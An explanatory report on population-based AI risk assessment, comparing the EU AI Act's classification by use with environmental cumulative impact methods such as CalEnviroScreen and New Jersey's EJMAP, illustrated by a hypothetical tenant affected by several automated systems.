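# Assessing AI risk by the population exposed rather than the technology deployed

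## The two methods and the question between them

Population-based assessment of AI risk starts with a group of people and everything they are exposed to, rather than with one AI system. Most AI laws classify systems by purpose, so software for ranking job applicants counts as riskier than a spam filter, regardless of who the applicants are. The main model for the population-based approach is environmental regulation in several US states, where regulators pick a community, add up the pollution and hardship already there, and ask whether it can bear another factory or landfill.

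A hypothetical case shows how the two approaches differ. A low-income tenant claims benefits, and the benefits agency checks her eligibility with an automated system. A landlord's screening company scores her application for a cheaper apartment, an employer's software ranks her job application, and a lender's model decides on her loan. When she receives a notice that her benefits will stop, she asks a chatbot what to do. Each of these five systems may pass its own review. The agency may have measured its error rate, the employer may have tested for bias, and the chatbot's developer may have checked its model for dangerous abilities. But none of the reviewers looks at the tenant, so none would notice if the same wrong record caused her to lose her benefits and be refused the apartment and the loan in a single month.

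One system may also use another's output. If the screening company buys the lender's score, a score that hurts someone's loan application can also hurt their apartment application. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) calls this cascading algorithmic bias and found it prominent in several of the cases it examined. The paper calls for formal models of how discrimination compounds along such a chain and for tools to trace it, which suggests that investigators had neither.

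### Risk and its parts

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The EU AI Act uses the same definition (*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, 2026). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies it to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

The probability and severity of harm depend on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a source of possible harm. Exposure is how many people a hazard reaches, how often and how strongly. Vulnerability is how much harm a given exposure does to a person or group because of their circumstances.

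Suppose the benefits system has a fault that delays some payments. The fault is the hazard. Exposure is the number of claimants it affects and how many times a year it affects them. Vulnerability is how badly a late payment harms each claimant. Two claimants may both have a one in a hundred chance of a late payment, but it is a nuisance for the one with three months' savings, while for the tenant it means missed rent and perhaps an eviction notice.

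Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, brought these distinctions to AI from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, along with a fourth term, response, for measures that already counteract the risk. In their scheme, hazards and responses set the likelihood of a bad event. Its severity depends on how intense the hazard is, what it threatens, and how vulnerable the people involved are. In their example, a system that predicts reoffending, the hazards include opacity and poor training data, and the vulnerabilities include ethnicity, economic conditions and education. They treat legal principles, such as equality and the right to a defence, as what is exposed. This notion of exposure is wider than a count of people and contacts, but it is less useful for seeing concentration because it doesn't record how often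 the same person is hit, such as a tenant hit five times in one month.

Technical standards often use "vulnerability" to mean a weakness in the AI system itself, whereas environmental regulation uses it to refer to people.

### Two starting points

Application-based classification sorts AI systems into risk levels by their intended use, such as hiring or credit scoring. Lawmakers list the uses and attach duties to each level, and companies work out where their products fall. The EU AI Act is the best-known example. The method is practical because a company can know its duties before it sells anything, and an inspector can examine one product without studying everything else that affects the people it is used on.

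Ferrigno and colleagues object that fixing a risk level by intended use settles the balance between rights and benefits in advance, with no room to adjust when circumstances change, so the rules can turn out too strict or too lenient. They would rather assess scenarios in which several risk factors interact. But each assessment would still cover a single AI system or model. The five assessments involving the tenant would each improve, but none would cover her situation as a whole.

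Cumulative impact assessment estimates the combined burden of many stressors on one community, including social conditions that make harm worse. A stressor is anything that adds to that burden, such as a pollutant, poverty or, if the method were applied to AI, an automated decision system. The assessor first works out what already affects the residents, then considers a proposed facility. A plant with modest emissions can meet every limit on its own and still be the wrong thing to build next to three other plants, in a neighborhood where many residents have asthma and few have a doctor.

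### Where cumulative impact assessment came from

The idea of adding up small impacts is older than the concern with who bears them. *Cumulative Impacts Research* (Julius, Mazur and colleagues, 2022), a report for the research office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), traces the earliest known definition of cumulative impacts to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. Federal regulations added a definition in 1978. Under both, an analyst adds the effects of a proposed project to those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, since minor effects can add up to a serious one. Neither definition mentions the income or health of the people living nearby.

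The environmental justice movement, which opposes the concentration of pollution in poor and minority communities, drew attention to those people. Its founding episode took place in Warren County, North Carolina, where the state wanted to bury soil containing PCBs, toxic industrial chemicals dumped illegally along 240 miles of the state's roads. Residents fought the landfill with legal and scientific challenges for four years. In 1982, after the court cases were lost, a broader coalition tried to stop the trucks. According to UNC Libraries, the protests lasted seven weeks and led to more than 500 arrests, but the state still brought more than 7,000 truckloads into a community that was 60% Black.

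The protesters failed to stop the landfill, but they drew attention to the pattern behind it. *Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology* (Paul, 2025) recounts that in 1983 the US General Accounting Office documented a correlation between the location of hazardous waste facilities and the race of the people living around them. In 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to address unequal environmental and health effects on minority and low-income populations. These early arguments were mostly about siting, or which communities get the landfills. Cumulative impact assessment adds the claim that a community with several sources of pollution and poor health may suffer more from the next source than another community would.

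EPA asked its National Environmental Justice Advisory Council (NEJAC), a committee with members from community groups, industry, universities and government, how to act on that claim. Eighteen months later, NEJAC's *Ensuring Risk Reduction in Communities with Multiple Stressors* (2004) criticized regulation that handled one medium (air, water or soil) and one program at a time, and urged EPA to account for vulnerability in its decisions. The report counted a community as vulnerable if it was more susceptible to a toxin, more exposed to it, or less able to cope and recover. Because this definition includes exposure, scoring vulnerability and exposure separately may count the same disadvantage twice.

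The council also had what it called a "bias for action". It wanted EPA to find and reduce stressors sooner than a full risk assessment would allow, using quick screening tools to identify the communities in most urgent need. People who use the method still prefer a rough answer now to a complete one later.

In September 2022, Julius and colleagues at EPA defined cumulative impacts as everything that people are exposed to in combination, both chemical stressors such as pollutants and non-chemical ones such as poverty, together with what this does to their health, well-being and quality of life. They defined cumulative impact assessment as evaluating quantitative and qualitative data on those impacts to inform a decision. EPA's *Interim Framework for Advancing Consideration of Cumulative Impacts* (2024) uses nearly the same wording and applies across the agency.

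Some of the detail in the 2022 report matters for any transfer to AI:

- The group need not be a neighborhood. Julius and colleagues allow for individuals, places or "definable population groups", so people who share a benefits system but live in different towns could qualify.
- A stressor can change health and well-being for better or worse. A chatbot that helped the tenant win an appeal would enter the account as well as one that misled her.
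- Ignorance counts against adding more. Where nobody knows how non-chemical stressors act in combination, the assessor treats the unknown effects as risks, even without a clear causal mechanism. This is probably the most contestable part of the method, and AI companies would have an obvious reason to contest it, since very little is known about how separate AI systems interact in one person's life.

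Cumulative risk assessment is closely related to cumulative impact analysis but narrower. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, it calculates combined health risks from several stressors, while cumulative impact analysis also examines how those risks are distributed across a person's lifetime and across populations, places and periods.

Federal work on the method has since contracted. EPA terminated NEJAC on March 1, 2025. That October a National Academies panel, working at EPA's request, called for a dramatic expansion of cumulative impact assessment. The panel found that EPA's focus on individual pollutants and permit compliance had "failed to capture the full scope of harm" (quoted in Reilly, 2025, *National Academies panel urges more cumulative pollution assessments*). On November 14 EPA told the National Academies to stop all work on the project, so the pre-publication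 version of the report became the final one. EPA's *Cumulative Impacts* page, last updated in September 2026, still includes the definition and the draft framework, along with a notice that, because of a 2024 court injunction, EPA will not impose cumulative impact requirements in Louisiana under Title VI, the civil rights law on federally funded programs. The states have gone further, and New Jersey's regulators can refuse a permit because of cumulative impacts.

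### Carrying the method over to algorithms

Data & Society's *Measuring Justice* lists environmental impact assessments among the models for algorithmic impact assessments, along with human rights and privacy assessments, and reports few public examples of completed algorithmic ones. Algorithmic assessments mainly took from environmental practice the older idea of examining one proposed project, so each assessment covers a single algorithm.

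Rakova and Dobbe (2023) make the fullest attempt to bring in environmental justice as well, in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*. They argue that an auditor can't understand an algorithm's effects apart from the social and ecological setting in which it runs, and that the young field of algorithmic justice can learn from the older field of environmental justice. They take three concerns from that older field: how risk is distributed, whose experience is recognized, and who takes part in decisions.

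Their method is a grid of questions for auditors. One axis lists themes from environmental justice scholarship, such as everyday material life or people's attachment to a community, and the other lists the links between society, ecology and technology. Many of the questions concern the physical footprint of AI, from mining to data centers to electronic waste. Others are more relevant to the tenant, such as whether unequal access to an AI system, or to the internet connection it needs, leads to unfair outcomes, and whose knowledge counts when somebody builds or audits the system.

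Rakova and Dobbe also make policy recommendations. Auditors should consider more kinds of evidence and more perspectives, and report a range of options instead of a single verdict. People should have real ways to report harm, contest it and obtain redress. Evaluations should be grounded in a particular place, and local communities should develop their own audit tools.

The grid doesn't add stressors together or set a threshold for refusal, which seems deliberate. Rakova and Dobbe draw on scholars who regard risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis as narrow and closed, and who prefer public deliberation. A burden score would be open to the same criticism, because it reduces a dispute about how people live to one number. The argument for a score is that a permit officer eventually has to say yes or no, and a list of good questions doesn't settle which. Rakova and Dobbe therefore adopt the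 movement's demand for participation but not the regulators' scoring. Their audit still begins with an algorithmic system, although it draws a much wider boundary around it. Only their recommendation about place points toward an assessment that would begin with the tenant and her neighbors.

Paul's proposal is further from a working method. It extends a 1991 statement of environmental justice principles to technology in general. One of its principles is that everyone should share technology's burdens and benefits equally. Paul calls the principles provocations, says explicitly that they are not a checklist, and offers no way to measure a burden.

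No regulator or AI developer appears to apply a full cumulative impact method to AI systems, which would mean adding up the systems and social conditions that affect a group and letting the total change a decision. Applying the method to AI is still a proposal, so the evidence for judging it falls into two separate bodies, one on how the method has worked for pollution and one on how AI harm concentrates.

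### Whether concentration should count, and how

Suppose that in each of two cities, four automated systems together make 1,000 wrongful refusals a year. In one city the refusals fall on 1,000 different people, and in the other they fall on 250 people, four each. If every refusal is equally severe, an assessor who multiplies probability by severity for each system and adds the results will find that the two cities face the same risk.

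There are two reasons to think the second city is worse off. One is that the fourth refusal may do more damage than the first, because a person who has already lost an apartment, a job and a benefit has nothing left to fall back on. This is a factual claim, and if it is true, a more careful estimate of severity would capture it without any new principle. The other reason is moral. Harm to someone who is already badly off should count for more, even when the damage is identical. Measurement can't settle this, because people who agree on every fact about the 250 can still disagree about it.

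Anyone persuaded by either reason still has to decide how to count concentration. This means choosing the group, deciding which systems and conditions count as stressors, setting how much extra weight they carry, and naming the decision that the result can change. Much of this is already settled for a permit office because it rules on one facility in one known place. The developer of a frontier model decides on release for everyone who will use it, usually without knowing who they are or what other stressors they face.

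## Classifying AI systems by their use

The company that screens the low-income tenant for her landlord can illustrate how the EU AI Act classifies systems by application, assuming it does business in the European Union. Its software scores her on her income, debts and payment history, and the landlord uses the score to accept or refuse her. The Act has changed since legislators adopted it in 2024. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording.

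### From the definition of risk to the list of uses

Legislators decided in advance how risky whole categories of use are, so the screening company only has to work out which category its product belongs to. It does not estimate probability and severity for its own software, even though Article 3(2) defines risk in those terms.

A product's intended purpose determines its category, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act required these guidelines by February 2, 2026, and the Commission published the draft on May 19. Under Article 3(12), the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) sets the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Having a person check every score does not change the category, because the software's intended purpose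 stays the same.

The company then has to check the prohibitions in Article 5. Most, such as the ban on building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet, have nothing to do with housing. The ban on social scoring is more relevant. It covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behavior or personal characteristics, where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to the behavior. A score that uses rent and loan payments to predict whether someone will pay rent probably falls outside the ban, but one built from the tenant's social media posts might not. The ban is the Act's most direct response to the use of data from one part of a person's life in another, though it still concerns a single score.

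If no prohibition applies, the company turns to Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The list is exhaustive and has no entry for tenant screening, but the software is covered by point 5(b), on systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. According to the European Commission's draft, a credit score used to decide access to housing is high-risk even when the agency that produces it sells it to someone else who makes the decision. Software that a public housing authority uses to rank applicants for social housing would fall under point 5(a), on eligibility for public benefits.

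Some of the boundaries look odd from the tenant's side. Software that flags her payslip as a possible forgery is high-risk when the benefits agency uses it on her claim, but similar software that a lender uses mainly to detect fraud is not listed, even if the lender uses the flag in judging her creditworthiness. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about her claim is high-risk, but the general chatbot she consults about the same claim is not listed, though the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Screening software that looks only at criminal records, without judging whether an applicant will pay, also seems to be unlisted.

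### The provider's way out, and the duties

Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that its product isn't high-risk even if its use is on the high-risk list. The product must meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that turns scanned applications into text could qualify.

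The screening score can't be exempted from the EU AI Act's high-risk category, because the exemption excludes any system that performs profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like someone's economic situation or reliability. For other systems, the provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database before selling it. Authorities may later ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

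Because the score is high-risk, the provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists, examine its data for bias, document the design and make human oversight possible. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, must follow the instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it is being used on them. In the tenant's case, the screening company is probably both provider and deployer, and the landlord only buys the result.

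None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The legislators delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They still require providers that use Article 6(3) to register, but with less information. They also added prohibitions, applying from December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

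The regulation also clarifies that if the first copy of a system reaches the market before the start date, the provider can keep selling copies without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that launched its tenant-screening software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private landlords for years.

### Where people already enter the Act

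The Act does take account of who is on the receiving end of a system, in at least four places.

| Provision | What it covers about people | Who applies it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b) | Bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, distort behavior, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm | Providers and deployers | February 2, 2025 |
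| Article 7(2) | Criteria for extending Annex III, including disproportionate effects on one group, dependence on the outcome, and a vulnerable position | European Commission | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 9(9) | Consideration of likely adverse impact on under-18s and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Article 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment, which lists the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them | Some deployers of Annex III systems | December 2, 2027 |

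Only the ban in Article 5(1)(b) applies today, and it wouldn't help the tenant because it covers only harm caused by distorting people's behavior. A lending app that pushed people in debt toward ruinous loans might break the rule, but a score that keeps her from renting an apartment doesn't change how she behaves.

The criteria in Article 7(2) come closest to what an environmental regulator would want to know. They include how intense the harm is, whether people can realistically opt out, how easy the outcome is to reverse, and whether those harmed are in a weak position because of their economic or social circumstances. The Commission could use them to add tenant screening to Annex III, since housing counts as an essential private service. But the criteria apply to tenant screening as a kind of use, not to a particular company's product in a particular city.

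Article 9 does apply to the particular product, but its third paragraph covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by supplying technical information. That excludes a shortage of cheap apartments and another company's mistake. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3(13) defines to include misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems. This may not cover the tenant's case, because misuse means use outside the intended purpose, and all five systems could be doing what their providers intended.

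Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of credit scoring or of life and health insurance pricing must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a listed system. Critical infrastructure is exempt. The screening company would have to do an assessment, but a private employer ranking job applicants usually would not. Ferrigno and colleagues describe the assessment as covering marginalized groups and environmental effects, with six weeks for equality bodies and others to comment, but the current text of Article 27 contains none of this. Article 27 requires the deployer to describe how and how often it will use the system, the groups likely to be affected "in the specific context", the risks to them, the human oversight, and the plan if things go wrong. A deployer may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases.

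None of the four provisions requires anyone to find out what else already affects the same people. The screening company could conscientiously list low-income applicants as an affected group and never learn that many of them had just lost their benefits because of another system's error.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, several AI systems that jointly influence one decision about a person count as a single system, so that a provider can't escape the rules by splitting its product into harmless-looking parts. But refusing someone an apartment and refusing them a loan are two decisions, so they are assessed separately even if the same wrong record caused both.

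### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's first attempt, the 2024 law SB 24-205, covered tenants more directly. It applied to AI systems that made consequential decisions about people or were a substantial factor in them. These included decisions about housing, employment, lending, insurance, health care and government services, so the law could cover a tenant-screening tool without treating it as credit scoring. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact between groups defined by traits such as race, age or disability. Deployers also had to run a risk management program and carry out impact assessments.

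None of this took effect. Legislators postponed the start to June 30, 2026, and on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments. Most of what remains protects people individually, through notice that an automated tool is in use, an explanation after a refusal, and a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

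A tenant whose record is wrong may benefit more from the chance to correct it than from an assessment she never sees. But she has to notice the error and pursue it with each company separately, and the statute no longer requires deployers to examine how their decisions affect a group as a whole.

### Risk hacking

Under the EU AI Act, the definition of risk still matters once a system is on the high-risk list, because the provider must estimate risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. It also matters for prohibitions that depend on harm being reasonably likely. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that neither the Act nor the Commission has supplied a method for calculating risk. Providers and deployers can therefore choose the interpretation that makes their risk look lowest, which the paper calls risk hacking.

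The probability of harm depends partly on which event the provider counts. Suppose the screening software wrongly refuses one applicant in a thousand and handles 10,000 applications a year. Each application has a 0.1% chance of ending in a wrongful refusal, while the chance of at least one wrongful refusal during the year is above 99.9%. A tenant who applies for twenty apartments has about a 2% chance of at least one wrongful refusal if the errors are independent. If a single wrong record causes all of a person's errors, the chance falls toward 0.1%, but the tenant with that record loses all twenty apartments. These figures all describe the same software, and the Act doesn't settle which one the provider should report.

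Providers that want to report a low risk also have a reason to test less. A provider that tests 100 applications and finds no wrongful refusals can report a probability of zero. A cautious statistician would say that the true rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean 300 wrongful refusals a year at 10,000 applications a year.

Severity is even harder to assess, because there is no agreed unit for a loss of dignity or privacy. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead of pricing them. They add that severity depends on whose perspective the assessor takes, so an assessor could measure the harm to a typical applicant rather than to someone about to lose her home.

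There is also more than one way to combine the two. The simplest is expected risk, the sum over all possible events of probability times severity:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of event E and s(E) is its severity. Under this formula, a catastrophic but very unlikely harm can count as a small risk. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead follows a severity-first approach, in which the assessor first asks how bad the harm would be and considers probability only if it is bad enough. The assessor then weighs the result against the benefits of the system's purpose and the costs of regulating it. They see this approach in the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, which has exceptions but doesn't depend on the probability of harm. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, so that it is easier to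 notice when an assessor has chosen the one that makes a system look safer.

Their argument is a prediction based on incentives, and the rules it mainly concerns don't apply until December 2027. They also see more room for manipulation in Article 6(3) than the European Commission does, because they read it as requiring the provider to carry out a concrete risk assessment. The Commission holds that the article's four conditions are exhaustive and that the provider makes no separate estimate of risk. If the Commission is right, a provider trying to avoid the high-risk classification would gain more by describing its software's task modestly than by adjusting a probability.

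Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies will divide up, relabel or relocate their systems to fit the categories, so that compliance rises while harm moves elsewhere. He derives this from the theory of complex systems and gives no cases. The Commission's rule on joint assessment already addresses the most obvious of these tactics. His more general objection, that some harms come from the interaction of systems that would each be acceptable alone, is harder to answer.

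### Borrowing the climate scientists' model

In 2024, Claudio Novelli and four colleagues proposed that risk assessment under the AI Act break risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, as climate scientists do. The result would then depend partly on who is affected. Ferrigno and colleagues build on that framework and work through "what-if" scenarios. An assessor starts from a broad setting, such as AI in law enforcement, and divides it into specific ones, such as facial recognition or predictive policing. For each, the assessor identifies which legal obligations apply and which rights could be harmed. They present this as qualitative reasoning and leave a formal model to future work, so anyone who wants a numerical score has to work out how to calculate it.

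A simple risk assessment multiplies the error rate by the number of people exposed and by the harm each error does, separately for each group. Suppose the screening software wrongly refuses one applicant in 200. In one city, 9,000 applicants have somewhere else to live, and a wrongful refusal does each of them one unit of harm. Another 1,000 are about to become homeless, and a wrongful refusal does each of them ten units. The software makes 45 errors in the larger group and 5 in the smaller, for a total of 95 units of harm, more than half of it in the smaller group. In a second city with the same number of applicants, half are about to become homeless. The same software, with the same error rate, does 275 units of harm there, almost three times as much. Its classification under Annex III is the same in both cities.

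The vulnerability figure could also account for the tenant's other troubles. If she has just lost her benefits, being refused an apartment harms her more. But the assessor takes her situation as given, and whoever assesses the benefits system would treat the housing refusal as background, so neither would examine the combined effect. The model also gives a provider more choices about which numbers to use, including which city to take as the example, so without an agreed method it could make risk hacking easier.

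### The case for a list

The main advantage of classifying by use is predictability. The uses in Annex III change only through a formal procedure with fixed conditions, and the classification is the same in every member state. If the risk level depended on vulnerability, the screening software could be high-risk in one city and not in the next, and its level could change when a local factory closed. Classifying by use is not fully predictable, since the Commission's draft explanation of Annex III runs to well over a hundred pages, but disputed categories are still easier to plan around than categories that change with local conditions.

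A list of high-risk uses can be applied before an AI system is released. The provider must judge the system's intended purpose before it reaches the market, when nobody has used it and the exposed population can only be guessed. Legislators also chose uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits because a wrong decision there can do serious damage, so the list already covers many of the situations where people's vulnerability matters most.

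The strongest practical argument for classifying by use is that it requires no information about individuals. Tracing what several systems do to one tenant could mean linking her benefits file, credit record and job applications, and European law deliberately makes such linking difficult. Article 4a of the amended Act allows companies to process sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, to detect bias, but only where strictly necessary. They may not pass the data to anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

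These are good reasons for using a list to decide which companies have duties, but weaker reasons for limiting what those companies must then examine. A deployer that already has to describe the groups its system affects could also use public statistics to describe the other problems those groups face. Environmental regulators do roughly this, using neighborhood figures rather than records on individual residents.

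## Scoring the combined burden on a community

The best-known neighborhood figures of this kind come from CalEnviroScreen, a mapping tool that gives every neighborhood in California one score for its combined burden. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) launched it in 2013 as the first statewide tool for cumulative impacts in the United States, and released the fifth version on July 1, 2026. California uses the scores mainly to distribute money. By law, a quarter of the proceeds from its carbon market must go to disadvantaged communities, which the state has so far defined mostly as the neighborhoods that score in the top 25%. Those communities have received at least $7.2 billion since 2015, according to CalMatters (2026).

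### Building the score

OEHHA scores census tracts, which typically have 2,500 to 8,000 residents. California has 9,106 of them. *CalEnviroScreen 5.0* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) explains that data for smaller areas have wider margins of error, while larger areas such as ZIP codes are less consistent over time. But everyone in a tract gets the same score, so houses beside a freeway score no higher than houses at the far end of the tract.

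The agency then picks indicators that have reliable data for the whole state, which rules out some obvious candidates. San Francisco has data on indoor air quality, for example, but the state as a whole does not. No statewide dataset measures how much pollution people take in, so the pollution indicators are stand-ins, such as the tons of diesel soot that engines release nearby. The fifth version has 23 indicators in four groups.

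| Group | Indicators | Weight of each indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Ozone, fine particles, children's lead risk from housing, diesel soot, drinking water contaminants, pesticide use, toxic releases from facilities, traffic | 8.3% of the pollution score |
| Environmental effects | Cleanup sites, groundwater threats, hazardous waste, impaired waters, small air toxic sites, solid waste sites | 5.6% of the pollution score |
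| Sensitive populations | Asthma, cardiovascular disease, diabetes, low birth weight | 12.5% of the population score |
| Socioeconomic factors | Low education, housing costs, linguistic isolation, poverty, unemployment | 10% of the population score |

The indicators come in different units, such as pounds of pesticide per square mile and the percentage of residents in poverty. To put them on one scale, OEHHA gives each tract a percentile on each indicator, the share of tracts with a lower value. This ranking discards the size of the gaps between tracts. If five tracts have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 tons of diesel soot, their ranks are evenly spaced, even though the fifth has 25 times as much soot as the fourth. August and colleagues accept this because they trust the order of the tracts more than the exact gaps between them. They also want the highest scores to go to tracts that do badly on many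 indicators, rather than to tracts with one or two extreme values.

OEHHA averages the percentiles within each group and then combines the groups:

Pollution burden = (exposures + ½ × environmental effects) ÷ 1.5

Population characteristics = (sensitive populations + socioeconomic factors) ÷ 2

CalEnviroScreen score = pollution burden × population characteristics

Environmental effects get half weight because a contaminated site shows that pollutants are present in a community, which is weaker evidence than an indicator of contact with them. Before multiplying the two results together, OEHHA divides each by its highest value in the state and multiplies by ten. Both then range from 0 to 10, so the highest possible score is 100.

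August and colleagues work through the score for a tract in Parlier, southeast of Fresno. It has little traffic (15th percentile) but some of the most contaminated drinking water in the state (above the 99th) and heavy pesticide use (95th). Its exposures average 64.57 and its environmental effects, which count half as much, average 40.96, so its pollution burden is (64.57 + 20.48) ÷ 1.5 = 56.70. The highest pollution burden in the state is 82.39, which makes the scaled figure 6.88 out of 10. Two-thirds of the residents are poor by the tool's measure, and the rate of low-birth-weight babies is higher than in almost 99% of tracts. Multiplying the pollution figure by the scaled population figure of 8.78 gives 60.41, which puts the tract in the top 5% statewide, although its pollution burden alone is well below the maximum.

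The weights in the table are a side effect of how the indicators are grouped. Indicators in a group share its weight, so an indicator in a smaller group counts for more. When OEHHA added diabetes to the three existing health indicators, asthma's weight in the population score fell from 16.7% to 12.5%, although nobody had decided that asthma mattered less.

### Why the formula multiplies

Suppose the tenant who has lost her benefits lives in a tract with a pollution score of 8 and a population score of 9. A richer tract across town has a pollution score of 9 and a population score of 4. The tenant's tract scores 8 × 9 = 72 and the richer one 9 × 4 = 36, so the tenant's tract ranks much higher even though it is less polluted. Its burden isn't necessarily twice as heavy as the richer tract's, because the pollution and population scores come from ranks.

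Adding the two figures would also have put the tenant's tract first, by 17 to 13. The choice between adding and multiplying matters more when pollution changes. If a new warehouse raises the pollution score by half a point, multiplication raises the tenant's score by 4.5 and the richer tract's by 2, while addition would raise both by half a point. By multiplying, OEHHA assumes that the same pollution does more damage where people are already poor or ill.

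Multiplying the two scores sometimes ranks tracts differently from adding them. *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2023), an audit of the fourth version of CalEnviroScreen, gives the example of one tract with scores of 9.2 for pollution and 4.3 for population, and another with 6.5 and 6.1. The products are 39.56 and 39.65, and the cutoff for funding fell between them, so the first tract missed out. It would have ranked higher, with 13.5 to the other's 12.6, if OEHHA had added the scores. Multiplication favors tracts that are fairly high on both scales over tracts that are very high on one.

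The scientific case for multiplying depends on interactions, in which one stressor changes the effect of another. August and colleagues cite a 2016 study of postmenopausal women by Chi and colleagues, which found that the association between long-term exposure to particulate pollution and cardiovascular disease was 50% stronger in poorer neighborhoods than in better-off ones. If a rise in pollution was associated with 10% more heart disease in a better-off neighborhood, the same rise would be associated with about 15% more in a poorer one. August and colleagues also cite a study of children in Atlanta, where air pollution aggravated asthma more in deprived areas, and one in which lead exposure before birth harmed children's development most when their mothers were highly stressed.

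These studies make it likely that social conditions amplify the effects of some pollutants, though studies of associations can't fully separate poverty from the conditions that accompany it. They provide less evidence about the formula as a whole. CalEnviroScreen has 14 pollution indicators and 9 population indicators, which makes 126 possible pairs, and the formula treats all of them alike. Researchers have measured only some of these interactions, and unemployment is unlikely to change the effect of ozone exactly as much as asthma does.

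The size of the effect is also a guess. In the example of the two tracts, raising the population score from 4 to 9 multiplies the total by 2.25, while the measured difference between neighborhoods in the 2016 study was a factor of 1.5. August and colleagues point out that some people, such as children, may be ten times more sensitive than others to some chemicals, and that toxicologists already allow for this when they set acceptable levels of exposure. The evidence supports the direction of the adjustment, but these figures are too far apart to settle its size, which OEHHA chose for simplicity.

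### Whether burdens pile up in the same places

A combined score would matter less if burdens were scattered at random, since few communities would have many at once. Researchers had mostly studied one or two burdens at a time, but Paul Mohai and Charles Lee studied up to 13 together, including toxic air pollutants, wastewater and nearby hazardous waste sites. They covered more than 84,000 census tracts across all 50 states and Puerto Rico, according to the University of Michigan's *Vulnerable populations shoulder larger number, higher intensity of environmental burdens*. Their data came from EJScreen, an EPA mapping tool that the current administration has effectively shut down.

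Mohai and Lee found that burdens cluster, and that vulnerable groups make up a larger share of residents where burdens are more numerous and more intense. The link was strongest for communities of color and communities with limited English. Because all 13 burdens are environmental, the result isn't circular, as it would be if the measure included poverty. But Mohai says they had no data on the resulting harm, and calls it a reasonable and strong hypothesis that harm rises with the number and intensity of burdens. The study therefore supports the case for looking at burdens together, but it did not test whether their combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones.

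The choice of measure also affects the demographic pattern. Bakkensen, in *Cumulative Impacts in Environmental Justice*, compared two existing indices and found them only moderately correlated. Both tracked low income more closely than race, the opposite of Mohai and Lee's result. Differences in what each measure includes probably explain much of this. A regulator could get noticeably different answers about which communities are worst off from two credible indices.

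### Counting stressors instead

New Jersey looked at CalEnviroScreen before building its own tool, EJMAP, and chose a simpler calculation. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *EJMAP* (2022) describes a method based on census block groups, which are smaller than tracts. A block group is an overburdened community if at least 35% of its households have low incomes, at least 40% of its residents identify as minority or belong to a state-recognized tribe, or at least 40% of its households have limited English. Income and race therefore help decide which communities the law covers but don't enter the burden calculation.

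The department then checks 26 stressors, which it chose from a list of more than 60 by cutting those without good statewide data or a clear connection to the law. Most are environmental, such as heavy truck traffic, scrap metal yards, lead exposure and lack of tree canopy. The department classifies only two, unemployment and low education, as social determinants of health.

For each stressor, the department finds the median value among block groups that are not overburdened, once for the county and once for the state, and takes the lower of the two. The stressor scores one if the overburdened community is above that level and zero otherwise. The sum of these scores is the combined stressor total, which ranges from 0 to 26. The department leaves overburdened communities out of the comparison group because including them would raise the median and make a heavy burden look normal.

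The total then goes through the same test. In the 2022 figures, the median total outside overburdened communities was 13 for the state and 10 for Ocean County. An Ocean County community with 11 stressors is above the lower median, so it counts as subject to adverse cumulative stressors, while one with 9 does not. In industrial Hudson County the local median was 17, so communities there are compared with the state's 13. Using the lower median prevents high pollution across a county from making the standard more lenient there. As a result, a total of 12 counts as adverse in Ocean County but not in Hudson County.

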